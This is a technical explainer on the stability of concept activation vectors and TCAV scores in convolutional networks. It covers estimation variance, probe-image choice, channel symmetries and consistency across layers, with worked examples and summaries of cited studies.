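# The stability of learned concepts in convolutional networks across architectures, training data and layers

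## What is a concept representation, and what would make it stable?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that turns an image into numbers layer by layer and ends with a score for each class it can recognise, such as "zebra" or "tiger". Training sets the values the network uses to compute these numbers, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers between the image and the scores will stand for. Concept-based explanations are meant to describe those numbers in human terms. A concept here is a property that a person can name and see in an image or part of one, such as "striped" or "head". A typical explanation is that a network represents "striped" in one of its later layers and that stripes raise its zebra score.

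Evidence for such a statement comes from one trained network, inspected at one layer with one set of images, but users often want to know whether it holds more widely. For example, a developer who finds that a skin-cancer classifier responds to the rulers in clinical photographs will want to know whether the next version, retrained on more images or built on a different architecture, does too. Whether the explanation carries over depends on exactly what the analyst claims and how they found the concept.

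### Layers, channels and activations

A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. The layer slides every filter across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums then pass through a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter produces one map of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

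A layer's activation is the full set of numbers it outputs for one input, arranged as channels by height by width. ResNet-50, a much-studied network with 50 layers, takes in a colour image as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the output of the network's last block as a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels. By that stage, most of the spatial detail is gone, and each of the 49 positions has 2,048 different measurements.

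This array could represent "striped" in more than one way. The simplest possibility is a single channel that is active on stripes and little else. Network Dissection finds such channels by comparing the area where a channel is active with the area people have marked as showing the concept. A concept may also be spread over several channels. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes work in which combinations of filters represented concepts better than single filters did. A weighted combination of channels is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for every number in the activation. A concept activation vector (CAV) is one such direction.

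Both approaches need labelled images. Concept discovery does not need the labels, because an algorithm extracts patterns that recur in the activations and people name them afterwards. Automatic Concept Extraction, for example, cuts the images of a class into segments at several scales and groups similar segments together. Other discovery methods apply matrix factorisation to the activations. Some methods represent a concept as a region of activation space with a curved boundary, but most concept-based methods use vectors, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Explainability*. The CAV is the easiest example with which to explain what stability could mean.

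### From striped images to a score for zebras

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using "striped" and "zebra" as their running example. The analyst first collects a set of images that show stripes and a set of random images to represent the absence of stripes. Together these form the probe dataset, which is separate from the training data and does not change the network. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

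The analyst then feeds the probe images to the network and records the array of activations that each one produces at a chosen layer. Kim and colleagues flatten the array into a single list, which for the last block of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries. Alain and Bengio instead average each channel over all positions in that network, which leaves 2,048. The choice affects what a CAV can represent, because a flattened list has separate entries for the left and right of the image. A CAV built on it may stand for "striped on the left" if that is where the stripes are in the probe images.

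The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped images from the random ones. The classifier assigns a weight to every entry of the activation, and its decision boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side. Analysts use different methods to find it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes support vector machines, logistic regression and a simpler method that subtracts the mean activation of the random images from the mean activation of the striped ones, without a classifier.

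The shortcut is easy to illustrate with a layer that has only three channels, each pooled to one number. If the striped images have the mean activation (5, 4, 2) and the random images (1, 1, 2), the difference is (4, 3, 0), so stripes raise the first two channels and don't change the third. Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives the CAV $v = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$.

So far nothing connects stripes with zebras. For that, Kim and colleagues compute the concept sensitivity, the rate at which a class score changes when the activation moves along the CAV. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of image $x$, and $h_k$ for the remaining layers, which turn an activation into the score of class $k$. The sensitivity is then

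$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how strongly the class score responds to each entry of the activation. Its product with $v$ is positive when a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

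$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|} ,$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$. Here are four zebra images with invented gradients. The last column repeats the calculation with a slightly different vector, $v' = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, such as another draw of random images might produce.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity along $v$ | Sensitivity along $v'$ |
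|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −1, 3) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5, −2) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.75** | **0.50** |

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of agreement between two vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For $v$ and $v'$ it is 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. But the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.50, because image B's sensitivity crossed zero. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so B's 0.2 counts as much as A's 2.2. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a basic flaw of the standard score and replaces the hard cut at zero with a smooth curve.

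A TCAV score near 0.5 normally means the concept has no consistent effect on the class. Even a CAV trained on random images produces a score, so analysts also compute a null score, the mean over many random CAVs, and test whether the concept's score differs significantly from it.

### Readability, location and use

An explanation built this way can contain three separate claims. The first is that the concept can be read from a layer, meaning that a simple classifier can detect stripes in an image from that layer's activations. The second is that the concept has a location in the network, such as a channel or a direction in a particular layer. The third and strongest is that the network uses the concept to score a class, so that changing the striped part of the activation changes the zebra score.

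Separability measures how readable a concept is. It is the accuracy (or F1 score) with which a CAV distinguishes images with the concept from others. Part of what a classifier reads from a layer may owe little to what the network has learned. When Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the layers of a small digit-recognition network that still had its random starting weights, the error in reading the digit nevertheless fell from 8% to 2%. Readability also does not imply that the network uses the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that, in controlled tests on language models, classifiers could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it.

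A concept can be readable from a layer even if it has no effect on the network's output. Suppose we add a channel that responds to stripes to a layer, and set all the channel's outgoing weights to zero. Anyone inspecting the layer could then read "striped" from it almost perfectly and identify which channel it is in, but the network's output would be unchanged.

The way a network uses a concept can also change while the concept's location stays the same, because the two terms in the sensitivity formula depend on different layers. The CAV depends only on the layers up to the inspected one, while the gradient at a given activation depends only on the layers after the inspected one. If we keep the early layers fixed and retrain the later ones for a different task, the same probe images will give the same CAV, but a class's sensitivity to the concept may change sign.

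In real networks, too, how well a concept can be read from a layer can differ from how the network uses it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, and could read the shape concepts from every layer they tested with more than 93% accuracy. Yet for one class, the TCAV scores for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. A network also seems able to use a concept that is hard to read from its activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes object-counting experiments on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of object patches affected the predicted count, although linear classifiers could read the count only weakly from them. In the final layers, the classifiers read the count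 well, but replacing the activations had little effect. These results show that readability and use can differ, but not how common this is in convolutional networks, which are built differently from transformers.

The TCAV score is only indirect evidence that a network uses a concept. It is based on the effect of tiny steps along one vector. If that vector also responds to a second concept, a problem known as entanglement, the score mixes the effects of both.

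### What can change

An explanation is stable under a change if its claim still holds after the change, with everything else kept the same. "Stable" therefore means little unless we specify the claim and the change. There are six changes to consider.

| Source of variation | What changes | Do the vectors share one activation space? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated estimation | The draw of random images and the fitting of the classifier | Yes |
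| Probe images | The pictures chosen to show the concept or its absence | Yes |
| Layer | The point in the same network where the analyst records activations | No |
| Training seed | The random choices of a training run, such as initial weights and data order | Same number of axes, but no shared meaning |
| Training data | The images from which the network learns | Same number of axes, but no shared meaning |
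| Architecture | The number, size and arrangement of the layers | No, and often not even the same number of axes |

Retraining a network with a new seed also means estimating the CAV again, so the difference between the old and new vectors includes both estimation noise and the effect of the seed. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another for the same concept in the same network. A gap of 0.2 between two networks would then be no evidence that they differ, so any comparison needs the variation within a fixed network as its baseline.

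### Why vectors from two networks do not line up

The last three rows of the table have a further problem that better estimation does not solve. The order of the channels in a layer is arbitrary, so channel 17 of one network has no particular relation to channel 17 of another, even if both have the same architecture and were trained on the same images.

The argument takes two lines. Let a layer compute $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ and let the next layer multiply the result by $U$. Now reorder the channels with a permutation matrix $P$: replace $W$ with $PW$ and $U$ with $UP^{\top}$. ReLU treats every channel alike, so the new activation is simply $Pa$, and the next layer receives

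$$UP^{\top} P a = U a ,$$

exactly what it received before. In a convolutional layer, $P$ moves whole filters, and the matching slices of the next layer's filters move with them. The two networks give the same output for every possible image.

Suppose "striped" has the vector (1, 0, 0) in a layer with three channels. If we swap the first two channels, the same probe images give (0, 1, 0). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0, as it would be for unrelated directions, even though the two networks compute the same function. The sensitivity does not change, because a gradient of (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 2, 0) and its dot product with the concept vector is still 2. The two networks therefore have the same TCAV scores, although their CAVs appear unrelated.

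In a network with ReLU layers, multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the output unchanged. If the second channel is rescaled this way, a difference-of-means vector along (1, 1, 0) becomes one along (1, 10, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.77. Each sensitivity keeps its sign, because the gradient's component for that channel shrinks by the same factor as the vector's component grows. But the normal of a fitted classifier can shrink along with the gradient, so the TCAV score may change even though the network computes the same function.

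Some changes of axes do more harm than others. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) took a small convolutional network and either permuted and rescaled the channels of one layer or rotated them at random, mixing every channel with the others. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. Permuting and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than rotation, which the next layer cannot undo. This gives some support to looking for concepts in single channels, since the channel axes of a ReLU network are not merely arbitrary. In networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-50, channels can be reordered less freely, because layers joined by these connections have to be reordered together.

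If two separately trained networks differed only by such a reshuffle, we could match their channels and then compare the vectors. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trained with a different seed, and allowing only a permutation and rescaling of channels at the join. At most layers, the joined network lost less than about 10% in accuracy. An unrestricted linear map did clearly better, so matching channels recovers much, but not all, of the correspondence between two networks.

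Measures that don't depend on channel order also have limits. One popular approach compares how similar pairs of images are inside each network. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in networks with a single hidden layer and no convolutions. When the networks had spare neurons, two that computed exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated patterns of image similarity, and two that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. One of their constructions used a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, like the idle stripe channel above.

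## How much does a concept vector vary when the network stays the same?

Comparing CAVs from two networks requires first knowing how much they vary within one. Two people who analyse the same layer with the same striped pictures will get different CAVs if they draw different random images. The fitting procedure and the choice of striped pictures can add to the variation.

### The number of random images

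Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much a CAV varies with the choice of random images. They keep the *n* concept images fixed and draw *N* random images from the training data. This matches ordinary practice, since a concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concept images, has about 50 examples on average, whereas random images are easy to obtain. They measure variability by summing the variances of the CAV's entries over repeated draws.

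The result is easiest to see for the difference-of-means method. The CAV is then $v_N = \bar{x} - \bar{z}_N$, the mean activation of the concept images minus that of the random images. The first mean is constant because the concept images don't change. The second is an average of $N$ independent draws, and the variance of such an average is the variance of one draw divided by $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v_N) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z) ,$$

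where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of the random images' activations and the trace, tr, adds up the variances on its diagonal. Doubling the number of random images halves the variance.

Logistic regression, a classifier that estimates the probability that an image shows the concept, has no such simple formula for its vector. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance still falls as $1/N$ under four assumptions:

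- The random images surround the mean of the concept images, so that some lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term falls at a steady rate as the random images come to outnumber the concept images.
- The CAV approaches a fixed limit $v_\infty$ as $N$ grows.
- Extremely large activations are rare.

Under these conditions, $\sqrt{N}(v_N - v_\infty)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. This happens because the random images enter the equations for the classifier's weights through averages, and a small fluctuation in those averages shifts the solution by a proportional amount. The result depends heavily on the third assumption, which is that the CAV converges, and the theorem adds how quickly it does so.

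Wenkmann and Garreau tested the prediction on several networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, using the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For each value of $N$ between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs, each with a new draw from a pool of 1,000 random images, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the variance, where $b$ is the part that remains however many random images the analyst adds. The table shows their curves for the second of the network's four stages and the values calculated from them.

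| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.735 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.871 | 0.126 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.789 | 0.498 | 1.6-fold |

If variance fell exactly as $1/N$, it would drop 30-fold. Difference of means comes fairly close to this, but the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, does not. Nearly all of its variance at $N = 300$ comes from the constant term, so more random images would hardly help. This is possibly because the software goes through the images in random order when it fits this classifier, which adds noise. In a separate test on tabular data with logistic regression, changing the classifier's random starting values made almost no difference.

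Difference of means is also much faster to compute. *FastCAV* (2025) proposes a replacement for CAVs based on support vector machines, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite it for an average speed-up of about 46 times with difference of means. They recommend difference of means, with as many random images as is practical, to anyone who needs a stable vector.

### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

Each image's concept sensitivity is the dot product of a fixed gradient with the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off.

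They offer an intuitive explanation based on images whose sensitivity is close to zero. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is clearly positive, a slightly different CAV will not change its sign, and the risk of a flip soon vanishes as $N$ grows. But if the sensitivity along the limiting vector $v_\infty$ is exactly zero, each new CAV makes it positive or negative by chance, however small the CAV's remaining error.

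These images also tend to flip together, because they all share one CAV. Suppose 10 of 100 zebra images have zero sensitivity along $v_\infty$. If they flip independently, the variance of the TCAV score is $10 \times 0.25 / 100^2 = 0.00025$. If all ten flip together, the score takes one of two values 0.10 apart, and the variance is $0.10^2 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$, ten times as large.

Few real images will have a sensitivity of exactly zero. When the sensitivity is close to zero, the flipping stops with enough random images, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the sensitivity, so an image with a tenth of the sensitivity needs a hundred times as many. With 10 to 300 random images, a sensitivity close to zero may look the same as zero.

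For logistic regression in the same stage of ResNet-50, the fitted variance of the TCAV score is $0.0396/N + 0.00134$. With 300 random images, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 for one score and 0.054 for the difference between two independent scores. Two runs on the same network would often differ by 0.05 and occasionally by more than 0.1. With only 10 random images, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.10. Wenkmann and Garreau found that these figures depend on the layer and on implementation details, so they will not carry over to other cases.

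### Dividing a fixed number of images

Kim and colleagues recommended computing the TCAV score several times with different random images and averaging the results. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of an average over $s$ runs is the variance of one run divided by $s$. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing 2,000 random images into different numbers of equal sets. The more sets they used, the less the average score varied, even though each set was smaller.

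The fitted curve shows why splitting helps. With $R$ random images in total and $N = R/s$ in each run, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{N} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s} .$$

The first term depends only on the total number of images. The second, which comes from the plateau, shrinks with every additional run. For 300 images and the ResNet-50 curve above, the variance is 0.0015 with a single run and 0.0003 with ten runs of 30 images each. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs increased computing time by a factor of about 1.5.

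For a fixed budget, Wenkmann and Garreau advise many runs with a modest number of images each if the analyst wants a stable TCAV score. If the analyst needs a stable vector, for example to remove a bias from a network, they advise putting the images into one large set.

Averaging removes the scatter between runs, but the average converges to the expected score for runs of that size. Small runs give noisier vectors, which flip more signs, so their expected score can differ from that of large runs. Comparisons between two networks should therefore use the same number of random images per run, not just the same total.

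### Separability times run consistency

A CAV can also be stable without being any good at detecting its concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, therefore combine two requirements in one measure. They train a CAV $m$ times for the same concept in the same layer and calculate

$$\text{stability} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} F_1(v_i)}_{\text{separability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)}_{\text{run consistency}} .$$

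The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of concept images that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect. Run consistency is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of runs.

Mikriukov and colleagues used 15 runs with different starting conditions, which gives 105 pairs of runs. Each run used 100 images per concept, 80 for training the CAV and 20 for testing it. They examined three image classifiers and three object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. For the classifiers, the concepts were "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots". For the detectors, they were "head", "torso" and "legs", and the test images were made by pasting one to five patches from photographs of people onto random noise. The images without the concept came from the other concepts, so each CAV had to separate its concept from those rather than from random images.

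Their main comparison concerns the shape of the CAV. A full, or 3D, vector comes from the flattened activation, and a 1D vector from the channel averages. For a 2D vector, the analyst averages over the channels instead and keeps the positions. These are the results for the first layer they tested in the object detector YOLOv5:

| CAV | What it keeps | Separability (F1) | Run consistency | Stability |
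|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D | Channels | 0.749 | 0.977 | 0.732 |
| 2D | Positions | 0.427 | 0.522 | 0.223 |
| 3D | Both | 0.576 | 0.346 | 0.199 |

The 1D vectors are better on both counts. However, the F1 scores should be compared with what guessing would achieve. If the three concepts are equally common in the test set, a classifier that labels every image "head" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.5. The full vectors score only slightly higher, at 0.576, so in this layer they have hardly found the concept, in addition to being inconsistent.

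Deeper in the network, one factor can be high while the other is low. In the seventh layer tested, the full vectors reach an F1 score of 0.941, but their run consistency is only 0.664. Many different flat surfaces can separate a few dozen images in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two classifiers can do equally well with rather different normals. The 2D vectors in the deepest tested layer of ResNet-50 show the opposite pattern, with a run consistency of 0.976 and an F1 score of 0.423. They are almost identical in every run but almost useless for telling stripes from dots. It is better to report both factors, because their product, 0.413 in this case, does not show which one is low.

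Across the six networks, 1D vectors were the most stable overall, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend them as the default. Which layer gives the most stable vectors depends on the network. In some classifiers, however, full vectors separated the concepts best, as they did in every tested layer of ResNet-50.

### What averaging over positions discards

Averaging each channel over all positions removes information about where the concept appears from a CAV. This is usually desirable for "striped", since a pattern is striped wherever it appears in the image, but it loses useful information for "sky", which is nearly always at the top of a photograph. The pasted patches used for the detectors may favour 1D vectors because a head on a background of noise has no natural position.

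The average also doesn't distinguish a strong activation over a small area from a weak one over a large area. In a 7 by 7 grid, a channel with an activation of 5 at four positions and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.41, the same as a channel with an activation of 0.41 everywhere. Averaging can therefore hide a small but distinct patch of stripes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes taking each channel's maximum instead, which would be 5 in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

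Mikriukov and colleagues average the gradients as well as the activations, with a similar result. If increasing a channel's activation in the top half of the image raises the class score, and increasing it in the bottom half lowers the score equally, the average gradient is zero. The concept then appears to have no effect through that channel, although its effect depends strongly on position.

### Are cosines of different lengths comparable?

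Mikriukov and colleagues describe their measure as independent of the CAV's dimensions. In practice, it gives a number between 0 and 1 for vectors of any shape, but the same number doesn't necessarily mean the same thing across different shapes.

If a true concept vector has length 1 and each run adds an independent error with a variance of 0.0001 to every entry, the cosine similarity between two runs is about $1/(1 + 0.0001\,d)$, where $d$ is the number of entries. In the last block of ResNet-50, this gives a run consistency of 0.83 for a 1D vector, which has 2,048 entries, and 0.09 for a full vector, which has 100,352, although the error in each entry is the same.

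The longer vector does vary more in direction, but this need not affect the sensitivities much. With a gradient of length 1, the error in the sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.01 for both vectors, because only the error along the gradient affects it. If the true sensitivity is 0.5, the measured sensitivity is nearly the same in every run for both vectors, so explanations can be stable even when run consistency is low.

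Chance levels also differ. Unrelated random vectors with $d$ entries have an average cosine similarity of zero, with a typical deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.022 for 2,048 entries and 0.003 for 100,352. A value of 0.346 between full vectors is therefore far above chance. Mikriukov and colleagues give no such baseline for their different vector shapes. An analyst could obtain one by shuffling the concept labels and repeating the 15 runs, and could also compare the spread of the sensitivities directly. Without these checks, the gap between 0.977 and 0.346 shows that 1D vectors are more repeatable, but not how much more reliable the resulting explanations are.

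Shared training images can also raise the cosine. If each run splits the same 100 images at random, two training sets of 80 share 64 images on average. High consistency between runs is then only weak evidence that 100 new pictures of the concept would produce a similar vector.

### The number of concept images

The formula for difference of means is easy to extend to this case. If the concept images are also a random draw, their mean varies too, and the total variance becomes

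$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N} ,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the concept images' activations. With 50 concept images, the first term stays where it is even if the analyst collects a million random images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, take this wider view, derive the mean and covariance of several kinds of CAV, and warn that the choice of images without the concept can also matter a great deal.

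In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied only the number of concept images. More images generally made the CAVs and the sensitivities more stable. The stability of the TCAV scores improved less predictably because the scores again depended on images with sensitivities near zero.

Mikriukov and colleagues compared 20, 40, 60 and 80 training images per concept in all six networks. Stability rose with the number of images, but in most cases 80 images were only slightly better than 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 images in their results section, but at least 60 in their conclusion. A minimum of 60 would rule out the average Broden concept, and it is twice the 30 pictures that Kim and colleagues used for some of their concepts. Since the gains depend on the network and the layer, it makes more sense to increase the number until the vector stops changing than to rely on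 either figure.

### Noise from the gradient

A tiny change to an image can also considerably alter the gradient, the other half of the sensitivity formula, even when the CAV stays the same. Mikriukov and colleagues measured this by comparing the ordinary gradient with a smoothed one, averaged over 50 copies of each image with a little noise added.

In the first tested layer of ResNet-50, smoothing changed the sensitivities by an average of 21% for 1D vectors and 31% for full vectors. The sign stayed the same in 92% of the 1,500 cases for 1D vectors and 90% for full vectors. In the deepest layer, the average change was below 1% and no sign flipped. The gradient passes back through fewer layers there, so it is less prone to instability. Smoothing takes roughly 50 times the computation of a single gradient, and for TCAV scores this is most likely to be worthwhile in the early layers.

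### A repeatable vector can point the wrong way

Using more images and more runs makes a CAV more repeatable, but the resulting vector may still differ from the direction in which the activation changes when the concept appears. The classifier is trained to separate two groups of images as well as possible, and giving weight to channels unrelated to the concept can improve that separation.

In a hypothetical layer with two channels, stripes raise the first channel by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Brightness, which is unrelated to stripes, raises or lowers both channels together. An analyst who looks only at the first channel will confuse bright images with striped ones. A classifier can avoid this by subtracting the second channel from the first, which cancels most of the effect of brightness.

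Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, calculated how far this moves the classifier's normal. If brightness has a variance of 1 along the diagonal and each channel has additional noise with a variance of 0.1, their formula gives the direction

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.5}\right) = (1, -0.83) .$$

This vector is about 40 degrees away from the concept's direction, but it is the better detector. With equal numbers of striped and plain images, it would classify about 88% of them correctly, compared with 74% for the vector (1, 0).

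Measuring sensitivity along the normal can give the wrong sign. Suppose the zebra score has the gradient (1, 2). Adding stripes changes the activation along (1, 0), so it raises the score at a rate of 1. But the sensitivity along the normal is $1 - 2 \times 0.83 = -0.67$, which suggests that stripes lower the score. Using more random images brings the CAV closer to (1, −0.83), so the analyst gets the same wrong sign every time.

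Pahde and colleagues propose to use a pattern-based CAV instead. For each entry of the activation, it records how that entry varies with the concept label $t$:

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} .$$

When the label is either "present" or "absent", this is exactly the difference of means. In the example, it gives (1, 0) on average because striped and plain images are equally bright, so brightness cancels out. It also keeps the sensitivities unchanged when a channel is rescaled in an otherwise equivalent network. Unpenalised logistic regression changes them, because scaling a channel up shrinks both its weight and its gradient.

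To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues created pairs of images that differed only in the concept, for example by adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the resulting change in activation as the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older and simpler architecture than ResNet, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than CAVs from support vector machines. The support vector machine CAVs separated the images better, as in the two-channel example.

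This test somewhat favours the pattern-based method, because the average change caused by adding a concept is by definition close to a difference of means. Two further experiments are more informative because they test how useful the vectors are. The first used artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the wings or beak, that a network had to use. A TCAV score of 0 or 1 would show that the part had a consistent influence. Pattern-based CAVs gave such scores for every class in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the classifiers' normals did not. All methods succeeded in ResNet-18.

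In the second experiment, Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to stop relying on the timestamps, by penalising sensitivity along the CAV. Before the correction, an attribution method traced 62% of VGG16's prediction to the timestamp. This fell to 55% with the vector from a support vector machine and to 26% with the pattern-based one. In ResNet-18, the choice of vector made little difference.

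Wenkmann and Garreau, by contrast, found that different methods produced very similar vectors. The two findings need not conflict, because a strong penalty on large weights, which many classifiers include, pulls the normal towards the difference of means. In the two-channel example, such a penalty would limit how much of the second channel the classifier subtracts. How far a classifier's normal deviates may therefore depend on settings that papers do not always report. Pahde and colleagues also note that the normal remains the better choice for detecting a concept rather than measuring its effect.

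Pattern-based CAVs, however, exclude brightness only if it is unrelated to the concept in the probe images. If the striped pictures happen to be brighter than the others, the difference of means includes the extra brightness. Collecting more pictures of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the brightness from it.

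## Does a concept have the same representation in every layer?

A CAV describes a single layer, but users of an explanation usually care about the whole network. The developer of the skin-cancer classifier, for example, wants to know whether rulers affect the diagnosis. If every layer represented "ruler" in the same way, the analyst could inspect any of them.

Concept vectors from different layers lie in different activation spaces, so cosine similarity cannot show whether they represent a concept in the same way. However, the part of the network between two layers maps every activation in the earlier layer to one in the later layer, which lets an analyst compare the two vectors' effects on the network.

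### An exact definition

Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors layer-consistent if adding either of them has the same effect on everything that follows. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the layers, so that $a_2 = f(a_1)$. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = f(a_1) + v_2 .$$

Adding "striped" in the earlier layer and then running the network up to the later layer must give exactly the same activation as running the network up to the later layer and adding "striped" there.

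Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a) = Ma + b + g(a), \qquad g(a + v_1) = g(a) ,$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant vector and $g$ is periodic, which means that it repeats whenever the activation moves by $v_1$. They differentiate the condition and then integrate it, but there is a shorter argument. Choose any matrix $M$ for which $Mv_1 = v_2$, and let $g(a) = f(a) - Ma$ be the remainder (with $b$ included in it). If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent, then

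$$g(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - Mv_1 = g(a) ,$$

so the remainder repeats. Conversely, a function of this form always moves by $Mv_1$ when its input moves by $v_1$.

For example, the function $f(a) = 3a + \sin(2\pi a)$ takes a single number $a$ in place of an activation. Increasing $a$ by 1 always raises the output by 3, because the sine returns to the same value. Increasing $a$ by 0.5 changes the output by $1.5 - 2\sin(2\pi a)$, which depends on the initial value of $a$.

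A network could in principle approximate such a function, but Nicolson and colleagues think its period is unlikely to match a CAV. Without its periodic part, the function is linear, but ReLU makes the map between most layers non-linear. Nicolson and colleagues also show that no vectors are consistent across a sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU.

### Why a fixed vector fails

TCAV scores depend only on sensitivities, so two layers can give the same score without meeting this definition. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the parts of the network that turn the earlier and the later activation into a class score. Because $h_1(a) = h_2(f(a))$, the chain rule gives

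$$\nabla h_1(a) \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_2(f(a)) \cdot J(a)\,v_1 .$$

The Jacobian $J(a)$ is the matrix containing the rate at which each entry of the later activation changes with each entry of the earlier one. The sensitivities in the two layers agree for this input if $v_2 = J(a)\,v_1$, or if $v_2$ and $J(a)\,v_1$ differ only in directions that have no effect on the class score.

The Jacobian can differ between inputs, however, so the same earlier vector can correspond to different later vectors. Suppose only a ReLU acting on two channels separates the two layers, and the earlier vector is $v = (1, -1)$. At the activation (1, 1), ReLU leaves both channels unchanged, so $J(a)\,v = (1, -1)$. At (1, −1), ReLU sets the second channel to zero and small changes to it have no effect, so $J(a)\,v = (1, 0)$.

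Nicolson and colleagues attribute the problem with ReLU to steps that move a channel across zero. In this example, the problem also arises with steps too small to move any channel across zero, because the second channel is active for one input and inactive for the other.

The effect on TCAV scores can be large. Suppose the class score has the gradient (1, 2) after the ReLU for every image.

| Activation before the ReLU | Sensitivity before the ReLU, along (1, −1) | Sensitivity after the ReLU, along (1, −1) | Sensitivity after the ReLU, along (1, 0) |
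|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If 80 of 100 zebra images have the activation (1, −1) and the other 20 have (1, 1), the TCAV score before the ReLU is 0.80. After the ReLU, the score is 0 with one vector and 1 with the other. The concept of stripes does not change between these layers. The scores differ only because one fixed vector cannot match a Jacobian that varies between images.

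The gradient is the same for every image wherever only linear operations follow. After the last block of ResNet-50, the network only averages each channel and computes a weighted sum, so every CAV in that layer has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave the layer out of their ImageNet tests for this reason.

### Is the definition too strict?

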